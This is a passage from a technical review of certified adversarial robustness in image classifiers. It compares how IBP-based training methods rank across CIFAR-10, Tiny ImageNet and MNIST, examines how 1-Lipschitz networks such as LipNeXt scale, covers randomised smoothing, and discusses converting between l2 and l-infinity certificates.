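SABR's rank is the least reliable in the table. It is fifth on Tiny ImageNet with 20.96%, but De Palma's better-tuned version averaged 26.46%, which would put it second. Using that result raises the correlation with CIFAR-10 to 0.89 at 2/255 and 0.49 at 8/255. The correlation with MNIST at 0.1 does not change, and the correlation with MNIST at 0.3 falls to −0.23. This corrects only SABR's result, and STAPS and TAPS might also improve with the same care. Still, it removes the most striking disagreement between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet, which is that SABR led CROWN-IBP by 7 points on CIFAR-10 but trailed it by half a point on Tiny ImageNet.

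Mao and colleagues also tested whether certified accuracy predicts performance on corrupted images. They ran their MNIST networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. The ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking on these images. A user who expects ordinary corruption rather than attacks therefore cannot use certified scores to choose a method.

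### Dataset or radius

These comparisons change both the dataset and the radius. Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 both use a small radius, so the high correlation between them may be due mostly to the radius rather than the images.

The two CIFAR-10 settings use the same images and network, so comparing them tests how the radius affects the ranking. The correlation between the rankings at 2/255 and 8/255 is 0.43, or 0.60 with three-run averages. Both values are lower than the 0.77 between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet. Quadrupling the radius therefore changed the ranking more than halving it and moving to Tiny ImageNet, which has 20 times as many classes. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers six methods.

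The best settings follow the same division. In CTBench, the best IBP weight for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet was 0.05, which is closer to its best weight on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (0.01) than at 8/255 (0.5). At 8/255, the newer methods need most of IBP's constraints.

Distillation with CC-Dist also clearly raised certified accuracy in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result at 2/255 therefore carried over to the two larger datasets, but the result on the same images at 8/255 did not.

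SortNet's ranking also changes with the radius and dataset. It leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but not at 2/255, and on Tiny ImageNet it reaches only 18.18%, lower than all six CTBench methods. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large radii, where Lipschitz-based networks do better.

The difference between small and large radii remained when Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods more thoroughly. At the larger radii, IBP still reached the Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CROWN-IBP model with the highest certified accuracy had lower natural and certified accuracy than the MTL-IBP network in CTBench, and IBP's best certified accuracy was lower than CROWN-IBP's.

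MNIST at radius 0.1 is the exception. Its best MTL-IBP network used an IBP weight of only 0.02, which groups it with the small-radius settings, but its ranking has almost no correlation with Tiny ImageNet's. Saturation could explain this, as could the difference between handwritten digits and photographs.

Training the same six methods on Tiny ImageNet at a larger radius, or on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, would help distinguish between the two explanations. At CTBench's speeds, training all six once more on Tiny ImageNet would take about two weeks on a single GPU, plus time for retuning and verification.

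## What methods that already run on larger networks show

Two other families of methods prove robustness without a complete verifier, and researchers already use them with much larger networks than CNN7. The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network are built to limit its sensitivity to changes in the input, and randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of each image. Papers on both usually measure a perturbation by its ℓ2 length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), whereas the CNN7 benchmarks limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ size), so comparing the two kinds of score requires a conversion.

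### A certificate from one forward pass

In a 1-Lipschitz network, an input change of length r moves the list of class scores by a distance of at most r. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when the higher one falls and the lower one rises by r/√2 each. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · r, and the prediction cannot change as long as

r < (highest score − second-highest score) / √2.

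If the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.3, the safe radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. This certifies the prediction at 108/255 (0.42), the largest of the three customary ℓ2 radii for small images (the others are 36/255 and 72/255). The certificate requires only the forward pass that computes the scores, however many unstable neurons there are.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of such networks, gives the same rule for other ways of measuring distance. For ℓ∞, the divisor is 2 and the network must be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ distance, as SortNet is.

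A large margin does not certify robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gave a certified radius of 0.24.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. This bound can be far higher than the true constant. Thirty-two layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 21, which makes every certified radius 21 times smaller than a bound of 1 would. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of their input and so have a constant of exactly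 1. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and correct code. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code marked 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified at a radius of 1.58, although the network had adversarial examples within that distance.

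### From Parseval networks to LipNeXt

The first designs, such as the Parseval networks of 2017, added a penalty to the loss that pulled the weights towards orthogonality but did not guarantee it. Most later ones compute orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters at every training step. BRONet (2025), for example, builds its layers from reflections. LiResNet instead estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block during training and penalises the product of these constants. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and uses a training algorithm that keeps them orthogonal.

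Brau and colleagues decline to rank the designs, but Hu and colleagues list scores for many of them. The table shows some of these scores, in percent, all for networks trained without generated images.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: certified, 36/255 | CIFAR-10: certified, 108/255 | Tiny ImageNet: standard | Tiny ImageNet: certified, 36/255 | Tiny ImageNet: certified, 108/255 |
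|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | | | |
| SLL (2023) | 236M; 1.1B on Tiny ImageNet | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 32.1 | 23.2 | 12.0 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 26.2 | 8.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M; 75M on Tiny ImageNet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 15.2 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

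Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 rose by about 12 points in five years. Network size contributed little to the early part of this rise. SLL, a 2023 design with 236 million weights, was only half a point more accurate than LOT, a 2022 design with 18 million. On Tiny ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion weights did worse than Sandwich, also from 2023, which reached 24.7% with 39 million. Judging by these networks alone, larger Lipschitz networks did not seem worth training.

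### How LipNeXt works

Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from a weight matrix, so an orthogonal matrix generally doesn't stay orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix (its transpose is −A) computed from the gradient. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation, so the product is still orthogonal. In two dimensions, A = [[0, −θ], [θ, 0]] gives a rotation by the angle θ.

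Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long, so Hu and colleagues approximate it with I + A + A²/2 when A is very small and add one or two terms when A is larger. For θ = 0.03, the short formula lengthens each vector by about one part in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so at the end of each epoch the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

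Convolutions are harder to keep orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with wrap-around at the image edges, preserves all lengths only if exactly one of its weights is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned filters. In each layer, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a quarter of them shift by one pixel (equal numbers up, down, left and right), and a second orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again. The layer then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, its only nonlinear step.

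Before the final pooling, only the shifts move information across the image. Removing them lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowered both scores, to 79.0% and 67.4%.

This design suits current hardware. When training times are converted to a single machine with eight H100 GPUs, an ImageNet epoch takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion weights and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. BRONet's layers need high-precision complex-number arithmetic, whereas LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

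### Depth, width and ImageNet

To test how LipNeXt scales, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different shapes on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified them at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Each layer has two square matrices, so the number of weights grows with the square of the width but in proportion to the depth. The table pairs each wider network with a deeper one of the same size.

| Weights | 32 layers, varying width: certified (%) | Width 2,048, varying depth: certified (%) |
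|---|---|---|
| 64M | 22.9 (width 1,024) | 22.4 (8 layers) |
| 128M | 24.5 (width 1,456) | 24.7 (16 layers) |
| 256M | 26.2 (width 2,048) | 26.2 (32 layers) |
| 512M | 28.2 (width 2,896) | 26.9 (64 layers) |
| 1B | 30.0 (width 4,096) | 26.8 (128 layers) |

Each doubling of the weights through extra width added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped only up to 64 layers, but the evidence for this limit is shaky. The paper lists the 128-layer network again in its comparison of billion-weight networks, at 28.9%, and the two-point difference between the two listings is larger than most of the steps in the table. Among the billion-weight networks, the one with 32 layers did best at 30.0%, compared with 29.6% for 64 layers and 28.6% for 8 layers.

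The next table gives results on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Radius 1: standard | Radius 1: certified | Radius 36/255: standard | Radius 36/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | | | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | | | 52.3 | 40.7 |
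| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 8 points at radius 1 is measured against a LiResNet with about a fortieth of the weights, and BRONet has no result at that radius. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points. That lead shrinks to half a point when BRONet also trains on generated images, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many weights. The results show that a Lipschitz network can keep improving up to two billion weights, but they don't show how much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its design and how much from its size.

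### What changed between CIFAR-10 and larger datasets

On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's 64 million weights raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the larger network's certified accuracy was about 3 points higher at both radii, but a researcher who tested only CIFAR-10 at 108/255 would have seen no benefit from the larger network.

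Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. The number of images cannot be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images and the larger network improved there at all three radii. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, which may give a large network more to learn.

The drop disappeared when training included extra images generated by a diffusion model. With these images, the 256-million-weight LipNeXt rose from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, and a network twice as large reached 55.8%. A network with BRONet's layers and only 68 million weights reached 54.5% with the extra images, which therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two networks. The images also helped more on the smaller dataset, adding 7.7 points to BRONet's score at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1 on ImageNet.

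Hu and colleagues compare training with and without generated images, but do not vary the number of generated images. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%, and conclude that the gains probably cannot continue indefinitely.

The order of the methods held up better than the conclusion about size. At 36/255, LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt finish in the same order on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, but the gaps between them vary. The smaller LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet. At 108/255 the order also changes. SLL is 3.8 points ahead of the larger LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 but 6.0 points behind it on Tiny ImageNet.

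### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes how it classifies. The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the answer is the same for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

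where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64.

Smoothing works with any network because the stability comes from the averaging. Moving an image slightly hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies around it, so the vote shares change slowly even if the network's output changes sharply between nearby images. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is in effect another Lipschitz method. After conversion with Φ⁻¹, each class's share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network.

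Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so researchers estimate them from 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies and state a certificate with, say, 99.9% confidence. The sample size also limits the radius. If the network classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, p_A is at least 0.99993 at that confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the standard datasets. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and many later papers did the same. More recent methods use a diffusion model to remove noise from the noisy copies of each image before a large classifier labels them. Because certification takes so much computation, papers usually certify only about 500 test images.

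In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers to give noisy and clean versions of an image similar internal representations, then fine-tuned them as classifiers. On ImageNet, their largest model had a certified accuracy of 64.0% at radius 0.5, 51.2% at 1.0, 40.0% at 1.5 and 32.6% at 2.0. These scores probably come from several networks, because they fine-tuned one for each noise level. Certifying an image took 1 minute and 41 seconds. The score at radius 1 is more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%, but the guarantee is probabilistic and the score has a sampling error of about 2 points.

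Larger models did better here as well. At radius 1, the largest model certified 5.6 percentage points more of the images than the second largest, and Lei and colleagues saw no plateau.

Their comparison also tests whether a method's rank on CIFAR-10 predicts its rank on ImageNet. Nine methods have scores on both datasets, and the rank correlation is about 0.7 at radius 0.5 and at radius 1. Two unrelated rankings of nine methods would agree this well about one time in 40. A method's relative standing can still change a lot between datasets. At radius 0.5, DDS, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was 3 points behind an older method called Consistency on CIFAR-10 and 11 points ahead of it on ImageNet. Many of the scores come from separate papers that used different networks, so the dataset is not the only difference between them.

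### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

If all d values of an image change by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate covers every ℓ∞ change of size ε only if its radius is at least ε√d. On Tiny ImageNet, d is 12,288, so an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 0.435, slightly more than 108/255. BRONet certifies 12.1% of the images at 108/255, so its ℓ2 certificates cover all ℓ∞ changes of 1/255 on at most 12.1% of them. For LipNeXt, the same upper bound is 18.0%. CNN7 certifies 30.67% of the images against ℓ∞ changes of 1/255, with far fewer weights.

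The table repeats the conversion for other settings. The CNN7 scores come from CTBench, Kaulen and colleagues, and De Palma. The smoothing scores come from Lei and colleagues and are for the nearest radii above and below the converted length.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 length | CNN7 (%) | LipNeXt (%) | Smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.435 | 64.41 | at most 45.9, or 55.8 with generated images | 61.4 to 73.4 |
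| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 0.435 | 30.67 | at most 18.0 | |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1.52 at 224×224 | 14.12 at 64×64 | | 32.6 to 40.0 |

These figures measure only what the certificates prove. The Lipschitz networks might resist ℓ∞ changes on many more images than the conversion shows, because the certificate has to cover the whole ℓ2 ball that encloses the box of permitted images. That ball also contains many images in which a few pixels change a great deal.

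Converting in the other direction is even less favourable. An ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 1/255, which is a 36th of the smallest ℓ2 radius in the Lipschitz tables. Mao and colleagues explain that bound propagation is poorly suited to ℓ2 because it would have to enclose the ℓ2 ball in a box. For a ball of radius 1, that box contains every possible image.

Smoothing does much better than the Lipschitz networks after the conversion. Mao and colleagues made their own preliminary comparison on CIFAR-10, using published scores for an adaptive form of smoothing and taking the best noise level at each radius. Smoothing scored 51.98% against 64.41% for MTL-IBP at 2/255, and 14.57% against 35.41% at 8/255. The converted result of Lei and colleagues at 2/255 is at least 9 points higher than that smoothing score, so smoothing may be level with CNN7 at that radius.

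CNN7's advantage looks safer at 8/255, where the ℓ2 length is 1.74. Standard smoothing with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, and the adaptive method scored zero at that noise level. The adaptive method needed σ = 1.5 for its best result, which cut standard accuracy to 39.86%.

On ImageNet, smoothing does much better after the conversion. The difference in resolution matters less than it seems, because enlarging a 64×64 picture to 224×224 multiplies all ℓ2 distances by 3.5, and the ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 also grows by 3.5, from 0.435 to 1.52. The transformers do benefit from finer detail, and their guarantee is of a weaker kind. Even so, ImageNet itself does not limit certified accuracy at 1/255 to about 14%.

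### What carries over to IBP-based training

The finding about width is the most likely to carry over, because wider networks did better with LipNeXt and, by smaller amounts, with IBP and SABR on CNN7, and the three methods have little in common. LipNeXt's best depth of 32 layers doesn't indicate how deep CNN7 should be. Orthogonal layers keep the Lipschitz bound at 1 at any depth, whereas IBP's bounds usually loosen with each layer, and accuracy under IBP training peaked at seven layers.

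LipNeXt also reached its size with a certificate that needs no search, whereas the best CNN7 scores depend on branch-and-bound. It might be possible to train a billion-weight network with MTL-IBP, but nobody could certify it with branch-and-bound.

The widest versions of CNN7 might overfit, as LipNeXt did on CIFAR-10. Their gains have been measured only on training images, while LipNeXt's drop appeared on test images, so those measurements would not have revealed a similar drop. Certifying the wide networks on the test set, with and without generated training images, would show whether they overfit too.
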